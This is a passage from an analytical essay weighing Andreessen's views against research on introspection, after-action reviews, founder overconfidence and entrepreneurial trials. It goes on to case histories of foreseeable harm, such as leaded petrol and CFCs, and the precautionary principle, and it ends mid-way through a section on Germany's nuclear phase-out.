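These studies offer Andreessen some support because they suggest that time spent on self-examination does not guarantee insight. But most of them compare people who already had different habits, so they can't show whether the habits or the outcomes came first. Anxious people, for example, may start diaries because they are confused about their feelings. The studies also measured mood and personality, and an unhappy founder can still run a company well.

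### Strawberry jam

The best-known experiment on the harm of introspection concerns judgement rather than mood. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 college students to taste five strawberry jams that trained experts had already ranked. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. The others answered an unrelated question, why they had chosen their main subject at university. The students who had not analysed their reasons agreed fairly well with the experts, with a correlation of 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none. For those who had, the correlation was only 0.11.

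Wilson and Schooler thought that people who look for reasons focus on whatever is easy to put into words. A student may notice that a jam is lumpy, decide that lumps are bad, and rate it lower even though she had enjoyed it. In another experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Those who analysed their reasons, or rated every feature of every course, made choices further from expert opinion than students who did neither.

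Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to take home and later measured how satisfied they were with it. This avoids the objection that the students in the jam study were entitled to disagree with the experts. After a few weeks, students who had analysed their reasons before choosing were less satisfied with their posters than those who had simply picked one.

In *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, published in The MIT Press Reader, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks point out weaknesses in the jam study. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have misremembered the taste rather than overthought it. In an early version, five students gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to prove anything. Wilson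 and Schooler themselves concluded only that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making".

Newell and Shanks also discuss the bolder claim that people make better complicated decisions when they don't consciously think about them. In one early experiment, 60 percent of people picked the best of four imaginary cars after solving word puzzles, compared with 25 percent of those who spent the time thinking about the cars. Many researchers could not repeat the result. In a much larger experiment with almost 400 people, about 60 percent chose the best option whether or not they had thought about it.

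The jam and poster experiments are still reasonable evidence that people can spoil a good first reaction by explaining it. But people learn what they like to eat by eating several times a day, while a venture investor makes a few investments a year and may wait a decade to learn how each turns out, so he has had far fewer chances to correct his first reactions. The students were also explaining a present preference, which is different from asking why a past decision went wrong.

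### Reviewing what happened

Research on debriefs deals directly with reviewing past decisions. The U.S. Army developed the after-action review, in which soldiers discuss what they expected to happen in an exercise, what did happen, and what they should do differently. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined results from 46 samples totaling 2,136 participants. On average, people and teams who held debriefs outperformed the comparison groups by 0.67 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who had a debrief would do better than about three-quarters of those who did not.

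*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) combined 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found a slightly larger average benefit of 0.79. That figure combines several measures of training, including attitudes and knowledge, so it doesn't reflect performance alone. Reviews worked better when people had an objective record of what happened, such as a video.

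These are large effects, and they count against the advice to move forward without looking back. But Tannenbaum and Cerasoli defined a debrief strictly:

- The participants take an active part instead of listening to a coach.
- The purpose is to improve, and nobody is punished or graded.
- The discussion is about a specific event.
- The information comes from at least two sources, such as several team members, or one person and a video.

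The definition excludes private self-reflection and diaries, so the results don't show that a founder benefits from thinking alone about her mistakes. It also excludes blame, so people in a debrief can examine what they did wrong without having to feel bad about it. This addresses part of Andreessen's complaint to Stebbings about a culture of guilt and self-punishment, though he allowed that some guilt may help to correct bad behaviour.

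Andreessen tries to do something similar himself. He told Stebbings that he admires *Extreme Ownership*, a book by the former Navy SEAL Jocko Willink and his colleague Leif Babin, and tries to assume that everything is his own fault. If an investor turns him down, he asks what he could have done better, and he finds that this makes him less resentful. He wanted to send the book to all the founders his firm had backed. Horowitz refused, because he thought the founders were already miserable from blaming themselves too much.

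*After-Event Reviews* (2005), by Shmuel Ellis and Inbar Davidi, compared Israeli soldiers who reviewed only their failures after navigation exercises with soldiers who also reviewed their successes. Those who reviewed both improved more. An investment firm could likewise ask why its good investments worked and whether it was just lucky.

Applying this research to business takes some caution. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child-welfare agencies, notes that researchers have studied reviews mostly in the military and health care, and less often in business. Most of the rigorous studies were done during training. A doctor who practises reviving a newborn on a mannequin learns within minutes whether she did it correctly and can try again that afternoon, but a founder may never find out whether her company failed because of her strategy, her timing or a rival's luck.

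### Personality and confidence

Studies of business leaders come closer to Andreessen's subject, but most of them measure something other than introspection. *The impact of founder personalities on startup success* (McCarthy, Gong and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 21,000 companies and uses software to estimate the founders' personalities from their Twitter posts. Successful founders tended to be more adventurous, more energetic and less modest than other people. *Elon Musk is an 'engineer' but Bill Gates is a 'leader'* (Braesemann, McCarthy and Kern, 2023) adds that calmness and confidence can make a big difference. Such research typically counts a start-up as a success if another company buys it or it lists on a stock exchange.

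This fits Andreessen's remark that many of the best founders are hard to upset, but it is weak evidence about whether they reflect. Trapnell found that reflection correlates with openness, and a love of adventure is one part of openness, so the same founders might reflect a lot and ruminate little. Love of adventure is only loosely linked to reflection, though, because a person can love adventure without being curious about herself.

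The study also doesn't establish that personality causes success, although UNSW's *Founder personality could predict start-up success* (2023) quotes McCarthy as saying that personality traits are "critical to elevating the chances of success". Founders may write more confidently once their companies are doing well, and they write on Twitter partly to impress customers and investors.

Economists have measured chief executives' confidence by how they handle their stock options. Companies often pay executives in these options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price. Because executives already have much of their wealth tied to the company, it is usually prudent for them to use the options and sell the shares when the price has risen a long way. Economists classify those who keep holding their options as overconfident, because they seem to expect the price to keep rising.

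By this measure, overconfidence has advantages. Alberto Galasso and Timothy Simcoe's *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* (2011) studied large American companies from 1980 to 1994. Companies with overconfident chief executives obtained more patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and the difference was larger in more competitive industries. *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (2012), by David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh, found much the same for 1993 to 2003. Overconfident executives spent more on research and got more patents for the same spending, but only in innovative industries.

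Overconfident chief executives do worse when they buy other companies. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate, in *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), found that their odds of making an acquisition were 65 percent higher than other executives'. When they announced one, their company's share price fell by an average of 0.9 percent, compared with 0.12 percent for other executives. Investors apparently thought the overconfident executives were paying too much.

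Overconfidence unsurprisingly does more damage in acquisitions than in research, because a research programme consists of many small bets that the company can drop if they fail, while an acquisition is one large bet that is expensive to reverse. This fits Bezos's distinction between decisions that are easy to reverse and those that are not. However, none of these economists measured introspection. An executive may be overconfident because he never examines his judgement, or because he examines it often and always approves of it.

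### Training founders to doubt

The strongest business evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers assign training by lottery. In *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues followed 116 Italian start-ups for about a year. All the founders attended ten training sessions on how to get feedback from the market. Half also learned to work as scientists do, stating a theory of why their idea should succeed, deriving predictions from it and testing them rigorously.

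A founder who wants to deliver lunches to offices might theorize that office workers eat badly because they don't have time to queue. She could predict that at least a fifth of the workers in buildings with long queues will pay in advance for a delivered lunch, then take orders for a week to test this. If only one in fifty pays, she has to revise her theory. A founder in the comparison group might ask some friends whether they like the idea, hear that they do, and rent a kitchen.

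The founders who learned the scientific method earned more revenue than the others. They were also more likely to switch to a different idea, but no more likely to give up. The researchers then ran three more trials in Milan, Turin and London. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) reports on all four trials, which covered 759 firms, including the original 116. In this larger group, the training made founders more likely to abandon their ideas. It also made them more likely to change course a few times, rather than never or constantly.

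| | First trial (2020) | All four trials (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 116 | 759 |
| Abandoning the idea | No more likely | More likely |
| Changing course | More likely | More likely to do so a few times than never or repeatedly |

The finding about changing course is the least settled. An earlier working paper by Camuffo and colleagues on the same 759 firms reported that the training led to fewer changes, and that firms with fewer changes performed better. The link with performance is weaker evidence than the effect of the training, because the lottery decided only who received the training. Firms with good ideas may perform better and also have less need to change them.

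Camuffo and colleagues think the training worked partly by giving founders what they call methodic doubt. These founders learned to second-guess themselves and did better on average, although Andreessen told Senra that second-guessing the individual was one of the bad habits that came from Vienna. They mostly practised deliberation, examining their ideas more than their feelings. The trials therefore count against "Move forward. Go." as general advice, but they don't show whether founders should also examine their motives.

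A venture capitalist could object that the average effect isn't what matters to him. Training that persuades nine founders to abandon bad ideas saves them years of work, but if it also persuades a tenth to abandon the next Google, his fund is worse off. The trials can't rule this out, because companies of that size are too rare to show up among 759 firms. Founders might reasonably see it differently, since they can't spread their careers over twenty companies.

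### What biographies leave out

In the Sozai transcript, Senra says the lack of introspection among great entrepreneurs was one of the most surprising things he learned from hundreds of biographies. Publishers rarely commission books about founders who failed, so those biographies are subject to survivorship bias and cannot show whether the lack of introspection helped them.

Suppose that 8,000 of 10,000 founders rarely examine themselves and 2,000 often do. If 1 percent of the unreflective founders and 2 percent of the reflective ones become famous, biographers will have 80 unreflective founders to write about and 40 reflective ones. Someone who reads all 120 biographies may conclude that introspection is a handicap because two-thirds of the famous founders were unreflective, even though the reflective founders were twice as likely to become famous.

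Biographers also have trouble seeing what their subjects thought in private. Carnegie's memorandum survives because he kept it among his papers. Andreessen told Stebbings that founders have almost nobody to confide in, because their staff and investors may lose faith in them if they admit to doubts. He thinks nearly everyone is tense and fearful but pretends not to be. If founders hide their doubts from investors, an investor is badly placed to judge how much they introspect, but Andreessen did not apply this difficulty to his own evidence.

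A better study would follow founders, including those who fail, for ten years from the start of their companies. Researchers could measure reflection and rumination separately at the start and ask friends or co-founders to confirm the answers. This would remove the survivorship bias, though reflective founders might still differ in other ways, such as having more savings.

To deal with that, researchers could use a lottery to assign some founders to review their decisions every month with a colleague and a written record, others to keep a private diary, and the rest to spend the same time on ordinary business advice. The study would need to be large. If 10 percent of founders normally succeed and the reviews raise that to 15 percent, researchers would need about 700 founders in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If success means building the kind of company venture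 funds depend on, and the reviews raise the success rate from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, each group would need nearly 8,000 founders.

Investors would be easier to study. A venture firm could have its partners write down why they accepted or refused each company and how likely they thought it was to succeed. Years later, it could check whether partners who had lost money in a field underrated later companies in that field. The firm could also have a randomly chosen half of the partners regularly review both their losses and the successful companies they had refused, then compare the two groups to see whether looking back reduces this bias or makes it worse.

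## Can harms be foreseen early enough to prevent them?

A founder who reviews her decisions every month can correct only mistakes whose effects have already appeared. If her product slowly harms people who never bought it, she may see no problem in her reviews for twenty years. How much anyone could know at the start determines how much she should think about such harm beforehand and whether a regulator can do anything about it.

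### Knowledge and control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, people can still change it, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). For example, planners in a city without cars can lay out the streets however they like, but they have no car accidents to learn from. Fifty years later they have the accident figures, but the layout is hard to change because thousands of people live in houses they can reach only by car.

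*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that people learn about a new technology's harms late because the technology is still changing and many of its effects appear only after people use it widely and arrange other things around it. Wildavsky recommended trial and error for much the same reason, but Collingridge worried that people might notice an error too late to correct it.

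Collingridge concluded that people should choose technologies they could correct later, rather than try harder to predict the future. He favoured technologies with low fixed costs and small units, and wanted several alternatives in use at once. He considered nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle inflexible, since they took years to build, cost a great deal and depended on specialised equipment. His remedy resembles Bezos's preference for reversible decisions, or "two-way doors", but Collingridge expected societies to pay for this flexibility. A country with many small power stations can replace a bad design more easily than a country with three huge ones, but its electricity may cost more. Genus and Stirling complain that he never explained how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how those people could gain any influence over it.

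Whether people know enough to act also depends on how much evidence they demand. People who insist on proof will usually act late, while those who accept a well-founded suspicion can act earlier but will sometimes restrict things that were harmless.

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton gave several reasons why people fail to anticipate the effects of what they do. One was ignorance, and another was error, such as assuming that whatever worked last time will work again. He called a third the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that people may want an immediate result so much that they never consider the other effects.

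Merton thought a certain amount of ignorance was reasonable, because anyone who tried to learn everything relevant before acting would have no time left to act. Andreessen could agree with that, but Merton's third reason needs a different remedy from the first. A landlord may not know that a new paint gives off harmful fumes because nobody has studied it, and only research can help him. But if he leaves his tenants' letters about their headaches unopened because he wants to let the next flat on Monday, he could have known by reading them.

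### Cluelessness

Some philosophers think the problem of foreseeing harm is much deeper, because nobody can foresee nearly all the effects of any act. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. The woman is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman argued that if the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, people hardly ever have any idea which acts are right.

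Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, accepts that even a small kindness has enormous unseen effects. If she helps an old woman across the road, she delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will therefore conceive a different child, and her kindness will have led to that child's whole life and the lives of its descendants. These effects do not fade with time, and they probably do not cancel out. For comparison, someone who bets £1 on each of 10,000 coin tosses will finish about £80 ahead or behind on average, and after a million tosses the gap will be about £800. So nobody can be much more than 50 percent confident that helping the old woman will turn out for the best.

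Greaves thinks people can still choose sensibly by comparing expected values, which are averages of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by their probability. Helping an old woman across the road might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but not helping her might do so in exactly the same way. If people consider the two possibilities equally probable, they cancel out, and the comparison depends only on the benefit of getting her across safely.

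Lenman rejects this step because it relies on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that people should give possibilities equal probability when they have no more reason to expect one than another. The rule can give contradictory answers. If a stranger is about to take a book from a shelf, dividing the possible colours into "red" and "not red" gives a red book a probability of one half, while listing ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves replies that this shows only that the rule needs limits. Statisticians who test medicines often start from something like it, and few people would stop trusting medical trials for that reason.

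Greaves finds other cases harder. A charity that gives out mosquito nets saves children's lives, and those children grow up and have children of their own. There are serious arguments that a larger population would do harm, and serious arguments that it would do good. The arguments are not symmetrical, so we can't assume that they balance. Greaves calls this *complex cluelessness* and suggests that people in this position should work with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between the two kinds of case fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

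A company can still make a decision when it knows the probability of harm only as a range. In the earlier example of a product that gains 100 if it is harmless and loses 1,000 if it is harmful, suppose the company knows only that the chance of harm is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 5. The expected value of launching now is 89 at the lowest chance of harm and −120 at the highest. If the company first runs a perfect study, with a delay that costs 20, the expected value is 79 at the lowest chance and 60 at the highest. The company cannot tell which plan has the higher expected value, but studying first would lower it by at most 10 and could raise it by as much as 180.

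Cluelessness also does not excuse builders who ignore a specific warning. Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if people have clear reason, when they choose, to think that one option makes it more likely, even if it remains unlikely. A chemist who says that a new fuel will fill the streets with poisonous dust has given such a reason, and nobody has an equally good reason to think the dust will improve people's health. The cluelessness argument is a stronger objection to confident claims about the very distant future, including both Andreessen's expectation that faster growth will benefit tens of billions of people and the certainty of others that it will end in ruin.

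### Leaded petrol

Petrol engines in the early 1920s often "knocked", meaning some of the fuel exploded at the wrong moment and wasted power. On 9 December 1921, according to Environmental Health News, researchers at a General Motors laboratory in Ohio tried adding a compound called tetraethyl lead to the fuel, and the engine ran more quietly and powerfully. The company sold the mixture as "Ethyl", a name that did not mention lead.

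People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. *Ethyl lead gas history* quotes the Roman engineer Vitruvius on the harm done by lead fumes and the physician Bernardino Ramazzini, who described sick lead workers around 1700. But nobody knew whether the small amounts in exhaust would hurt anyone.

Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* reports that in October 1922, four months before leaded gasoline went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". He expected lead dust to hang near the ground in busy streets. An assistant surgeon general proposed experiments, but the official who would have run them objected that they might take a year and would have little practical value, because ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. He suggested relying on the industry for data. The Surgeon General then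 wrote to the DuPont company, which was to make the additive. Thomas Midgley, who had led the research at General Motors, replied that the company had considered the question very seriously, though "no actual experimental data has been taken". He was nevertheless confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

This was a decision to learn by trial and error, which might have worked if someone independent had monitored the results. Instead, General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the danger, on condition that the bureau gave no progress reports to the press. By August 1924 the new Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors helped to create, had obtained the right to approve the bureau's papers before publication.

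The additive was far more dangerous in concentrated form. In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within days of one another, and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Reporters then learned of earlier deaths at two other plants. Kovarik, in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, counts at least 17 deaths and hundreds of poisonings among refinery workers. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned the fuel. The day after the fifth New Jersey worker died, the Bureau of Mines announced that exhaust from leaded petrol posed no apparent danger to the public. Cecil Drinker and David Edsall of Harvard criticised the bureau's study, and Alice Hamilton, a leading expert on industrial poisons, asked for an investigation by a public body "beyond suspicion".

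The factory workers' deaths did not prove that the exhaust was dangerous, since a worker might absorb more lead in a day than a pedestrian would in years. But the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted in April 1925 that the exhaust would poison pedestrians too, so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed (speech quoted in Mielke, 2018, *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). He also said that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would fail to recognise a mild case of poisoning from inhaled lead.

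If Henderson was right, ordinary use could never have shown whether there was a risk, because the victims and their doctors would have blamed something else.

### Robert Kehoe's demand for proof

On 20 May 1925, two weeks after the makers of leaded petrol stopped selling it, the Surgeon General brought industry, labour and public health experts together to discuss the fuel. Nriagu (1998) describes the meeting in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*. Henderson and Hamilton warned of the danger to the public. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive a "gift of God". Robert Kehoe, a physician who advised the company, promised that it would stop distribution "from that moment" if anyone showed an actual hazard. Until then, he said, nobody should throw away such a useful material "on the basis of opinion".

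Kehoe's demand sounded scientific, but the critics had little data to meet it because the companies had paid for most of the research. He did not say how much harm would count as a hazard or who would decide. A New York doctor proposed the opposite rule, that the makers should keep the fuel off the market until somebody proved it was not poisonous. Nobody could have proved that either, so whichever side had to prove its case would lose, as with the pesticide that may kill bees.

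The Surgeon General appointed a committee of seven experts, who reported in January 1926. They found "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline, provided that regulations controlled its use. They also warned that conditions might change if the fuel became widespread, and that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause chronic disease. They wanted the investigation to continue.

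The committee's plan was reasonable given what its members knew. It was a weak form of precaution that would have suited Collingridge, because the government could have stopped the fuel later if the evidence got worse. But the Public Health Service refused to pay for more research and took Kehoe's advice to leave it to the industry. Companies resumed selling leaded petrol in June. The lead industry built Kehoe a laboratory, paid nearly all of his salary and financed most of his research. For decades, his laboratory produced most of the studies of lead in the general population. Collingridge later named this situation, in which a few experts come to dominate a field, after Kehoe.

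The main challenge came from an outsider, Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had learned to measure tiny traces of lead. Kehoe had treated the amount of lead in a typical American as natural, but Patterson (1965) calculated that it was about 100 times the natural level. In 1966, Kehoe told the US Senate that nobody had found lead poisoning in young children with less than 0.08 milligrams of lead per 100 grams of blood. That threshold is more than twenty times the level at which American doctors now intervene, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*.

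Some of the delay was unavoidable. Mielke notes that before the 1940s nobody could measure lead in small enough amounts to understand its effects on health and the environment. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* dates the first convincing evidence that fairly low exposure reduces IQ to 1979, when Herbert Needleman and colleagues compared the lead in children's milk teeth with their test results and school performance. But in 1943 the doctors Randolph Byers and Elizabeth Lord had reported that almost all of 20 children who seemed to have recovered from lead poisoning were doing badly at school, which was a reason to look for damage in children who had never seemed ill.

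American regulators began removing lead from petrol before Needleman's study appeared. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, recall drafting the health-based limit that the Environmental Protection Agency issued in December 1973. Mielke gives more credit to the catalytic converter, an exhaust-cleaning device that carmakers had to fit from 1975. Lead ruins the converter, so new cars needed unleaded petrol, and if he is right, children were protected from lead partly by accident.

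McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated how many IQ points Americans alive in 2015 had lost to lead exposure. National blood tests of children began only in 1976, so for earlier years they inferred blood lead from the amount of leaded petrol Americans used. They then applied published estimates of how much IQ children lose at each level of lead. The estimated total was about 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970, more than forty years after Clark's warning, lost the most, at 5.9 points on average.

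The 824 million points include losses from paint, pipes and other sources. *Childhood Lead-Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At-Risk Housing Nationwide* overstates petrol's share by attributing the whole figure to it, although petrol was the largest source from the 1940s to the late 1980s. The estimate also depends on the assumed link between petrol and blood lead before 1976. Even if petrol caused only half of the loss, the average loss from petrol would be 1.3 points per person.

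### The alternatives in the 1920s

The makers knew other ways to reduce knocking. In 1921, Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol mixed with about 30 percent alcohol. Refiners could also have added benzene, a liquid made from coal, or carmakers could have kept to less powerful engines. Kovarik notes in *ETHYL* that one historian has used the controversy as an example of how a society might have chosen a different technology.

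At least one alternative to lead was practical, though none was perfect. A British company sold petrol blended with alcohol for decades from the late 1920s. Lead was cheaper, because a gallon of petrol needed less than a teaspoon of tetraethyl lead but a great deal of alcohol. General Motors could also profit from patents on tetraethyl lead, whereas anyone could distil alcohol. Benzene, another alternative, causes leukaemia, and *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* warns against using it as a substitute for lead.

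Alternatives matter because they reduce what people lose by waiting. When the makers suspended sales in May 1925, Americans went on driving. A few more years of study would have meant weaker engines or more expensive fuel, a real loss but a small one compared with a danger that several of the country's best experts had described in detail. The decision was also fairly easy to reverse in 1925, when the fuel had been on sale for only two years. Collingridge's dilemma therefore fits the case only partly. People had early warning and could have acted on it, but they demanded a standard of proof that only decades of exposure could meet.

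### Warnings that proved false

People who want more precaution often cite leaded petrol, but one example cannot show how often warnings are right. The European Environment Agency, which advises the European Union, collected many more examples in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The first volume covers fourteen hazards, including asbestos, X-rays and overfishing, and the second adds others, including leaded petrol. In 1898, for example, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was harming workers' health, but Britain did not ban every kind of asbestos until 1999.

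Such histories show that people often had warnings before a disaster. But the agency chose cases that had turned out badly, and a critic could fill two volumes with warnings that came to nothing, so a builder can't use these histories to judge how much to worry about a new warning.

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined false alarms in a chapter of the second volume, drawing on a 2007 paper they wrote with Martin Krayer von Krauss. They searched the literature on science policy and asked experts on regulation for suggestions, and found 88 cases that somebody had described as a false alarm. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted on the warning and later evidence showed that the danger was absent or minor.

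Only four of the 88 passed: the American swine flu scare of 1976, a fungal disease of maize, the sweetener saccharin, and food irradiation as a danger to consumers. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists were still arguing about it. In others, regulators had never acted, or the real complaint was that a rule had reduced one risk but created another.

This is good evidence that critics of precaution have used poor examples. It does not mean that only 4 in 88 warnings are false, although people sometimes cite it that way. The 88 cases were ones that somebody thought worth writing about. A warning that frightened a company into quietly dropping a harmless product would leave little trace, and so would one that everybody ignored and forgot. The reviewers also excluded unregulated dangers and unsettled disputes, which makes sense for finding mistaken rules but not for estimating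 how often warnings are right. Another reviewer might classify some cases differently.

How reliable warnings appear depends on which cases are studied. In a made-up example, 50 of 1,000 new products are seriously harmful, and critics warn against 40 of those and 190 of the 950 harmless ones. A historian who studies the disasters will find that critics gave warning in 80 percent of them. But a builder who receives a warning has only a 17 percent chance of having a harmful product, because 190 of the 230 warnings are false.

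Even warnings that are usually wrong can help companies decide which products to study. A product that draws a warning has a 17 percent chance of being harmful. With the gains and losses of the earlier example, a company should not launch such a product without a study, and a perfect study would be worth far more than a delay costing 20. Only 10 of the 770 products that nobody warned about are harmful, so studying one of the 770 would add an average of 13, which is less than the delay costs.

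A false alarm is not always a mistake, either. In 1976, American officials vaccinated more than 40 million people against a flu pandemic that never came, and some people became seriously ill after the vaccine. But the officials could not have known that the virus would not spread. Clifford would judge them by the evidence they had at the time, just as he judged his shipowner.

### Testing the hiding hand

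Bent Flyvbjerg and Cass Sunstein concluded that planners' failure to foresee trouble had done harm in nearly four-fifths of 2,062 projects, including dams, railways, roads and power stations. Flyvbjerg used these projects in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016) to test Hirschman's "Hiding Hand", the suggestion that people usually do better when they don't foresee trouble. If that were true, there would be less reason to regret missed warnings. Flyvbjerg reasoned that unexpected benefits should then usually outweigh unexpected costs. He compared each project's forecasts with its results and found that costs were typically higher than forecast and benefits lower.

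Lavagnon Ika replied in 2018 that Flyvbjerg had attacked a straw man. Hirschman was interested in whether people solve problems creatively once they are in trouble, which budgets don't measure. Graham Room also thought Flyvbjerg had misread Hirschman. Flyvbjerg answered that ordinary over-optimism explained the results better.

Ika has a point about the measurement. The imaginary mill from the earlier discussion cost 90 instead of the expected 70 but still earned 100. Flyvbjerg's comparison would count it against Hirschman, because its costs were 29 percent above the forecast and its benefits no higher than expected, even though it was worth building. Flyvbjerg's sample also leaves out projects that planners abandoned because they foresaw difficulties, which are the cases Hirschman cared about most. A better test would compare pairs of similar proposals, one abandoned and one built, to see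 what happened to the money and the people in each case.

The study is stronger evidence that planners could have expected an overrun without knowing what would cause it, because costs overrun so regularly. Flyvbjerg advises them to look up how similar projects turned out and adjust their forecasts. People who want a project approved have reason not to do this, so some of their ignorance is closer to Merton's "immediacy of interest". The study is less relevant to leaded petrol, because cost overruns fall mainly on whoever pays for the project, whereas lead harmed other people's children.

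### What Thomas Midgley could have known

Midgley also led the development of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in 1928. Refrigerators then used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a family if they leaked. CFCs were not flammable, nor were they poisonous in ordinary use, so they removed a known danger. But they turned out to destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which protects people from ultraviolet light.

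In 1928, the harm from CFCs was much harder to foresee than the harm from leaded petrol, although *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* describes the two as the same error. Nobody had warned about ozone, and chemists did not yet understand how it forms and breaks down. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the danger only in 1974, soon after James Lovelock had used a new detector to find CFCs in the air. Midgley could have reflected at length without thinking of it. With lead, he received a written warning about a known poison before the product went on sale, and he replied with a guess.

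After 1974, the makers of CFCs were in the same position as the Ethyl Corporation in 1925. DuPont promised, much as Kehoe had, to stop production if reliable evidence showed a threat to health. But this time scientists outside the industry kept studying the question. In 1985 British researchers reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, and in 1988 DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. The fourteen-year delay was long, but much shorter than the half-century that followed Clark's letter about lead.

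Asbestos belongs with leaded petrol, since inspectors could see the sick workers. Thalidomide is harder to place. A German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and it caused severe deformities in thousands of babies whose mothers had taken it while pregnant. Nobody had given a specific warning, but some drug companies were already testing medicines on pregnant animals. Whether such tests would have revealed the danger depends on the animal, because rats are much less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits. Historians could narrow the question by finding out which animals those companies used, how many they tested and at what doses. If the usual test would have missed the danger, the company was still careless, but running that test would not have prevented the deformities.

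For newer technologies, there is no complete record of warnings that includes the forgotten ones. A regulator could ask companies and their critics to write down, before a launch, what harm they expect, how likely it is and when it should appear. Independent researchers could check the predictions after five, ten and thirty years, whether or not anyone had acted on them. The record would have to include warnings from company staff, like those inside Facebook, because employees often see the data first. It would show how often warnings are right, who gives the most accurate ones, and which kinds of harm nobody predicts. It could not show what would have happened if companies had released the products they abandoned, so researchers would have to estimate separately what people lost through false alarms.

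## What caution and delay have cost

Economists have tried to measure what people lost when governments held back nuclear power and new medicines. Some of the losses are large, and they are the best evidence for Andreessen's view that caution can kill. In the manifesto, Andreessen writes that people invented the Precautionary Principle to stop the spread of nuclear power stations, and that deaths AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". He is wrong about the principle's origin, but he has a good case that giving up nuclear power led to deaths.

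### The origin of the principle

The term "precautionary principle" translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*. *Vorsorge* means taking care of something in advance. The West German government built the idea into its environmental policy in the early 1970s, and a 1974 law on air pollution and noise required the owners of factories and power stations to take precautions against harming their surroundings. In one of the principle's first major uses, in the 1980s, officials made coal-fired power stations, the main competitors of nuclear plants, remove sulphur from their smoke. They acted because acid rain seemed to be killing the forests, although scientists had not yet settled the cause.

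German nuclear law had used the same word even earlier. The Atomic Energy Act of 1959 allowed a reactor only if its owner had taken the necessary precautions against damage. But the act's first stated purpose was to promote nuclear power. In 1978, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the act in a case about a new type of reactor, ruling that citizens had to accept the small risks that remained after all practical precautions.

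Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". This version is weak because it doesn't support measures that cost more than they are worth. It doesn't mention nuclear power, and it came more than a decade after American utilities stopped ordering reactors.

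Andreessen could reply that the precautionary attitude existed before it had a name. In 1976, California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. The ban, which is still in force, was a strong precautionary rule, although it wasn't called one.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

In March 2011, a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Within three months, Germany had shut eight of its seventeen reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022.

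*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimates what would have happened if the ten reactors that closed by 2017 had stayed open. The researchers trained a model on hourly records of demand, fuel prices, weather and power station output, and used it to predict how much each station would have produced every hour with and without the closures. Coal-fired stations and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

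*The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2020) puts the cost of the phase-out at about $12 billion a year. To reach that figure, the paper estimates how much extra pollution each power station produced and how many people lived near it, then uses medical research on air pollution to estimate how many of those people would die from it.

| | Billions of dollars a year |
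|---|---|
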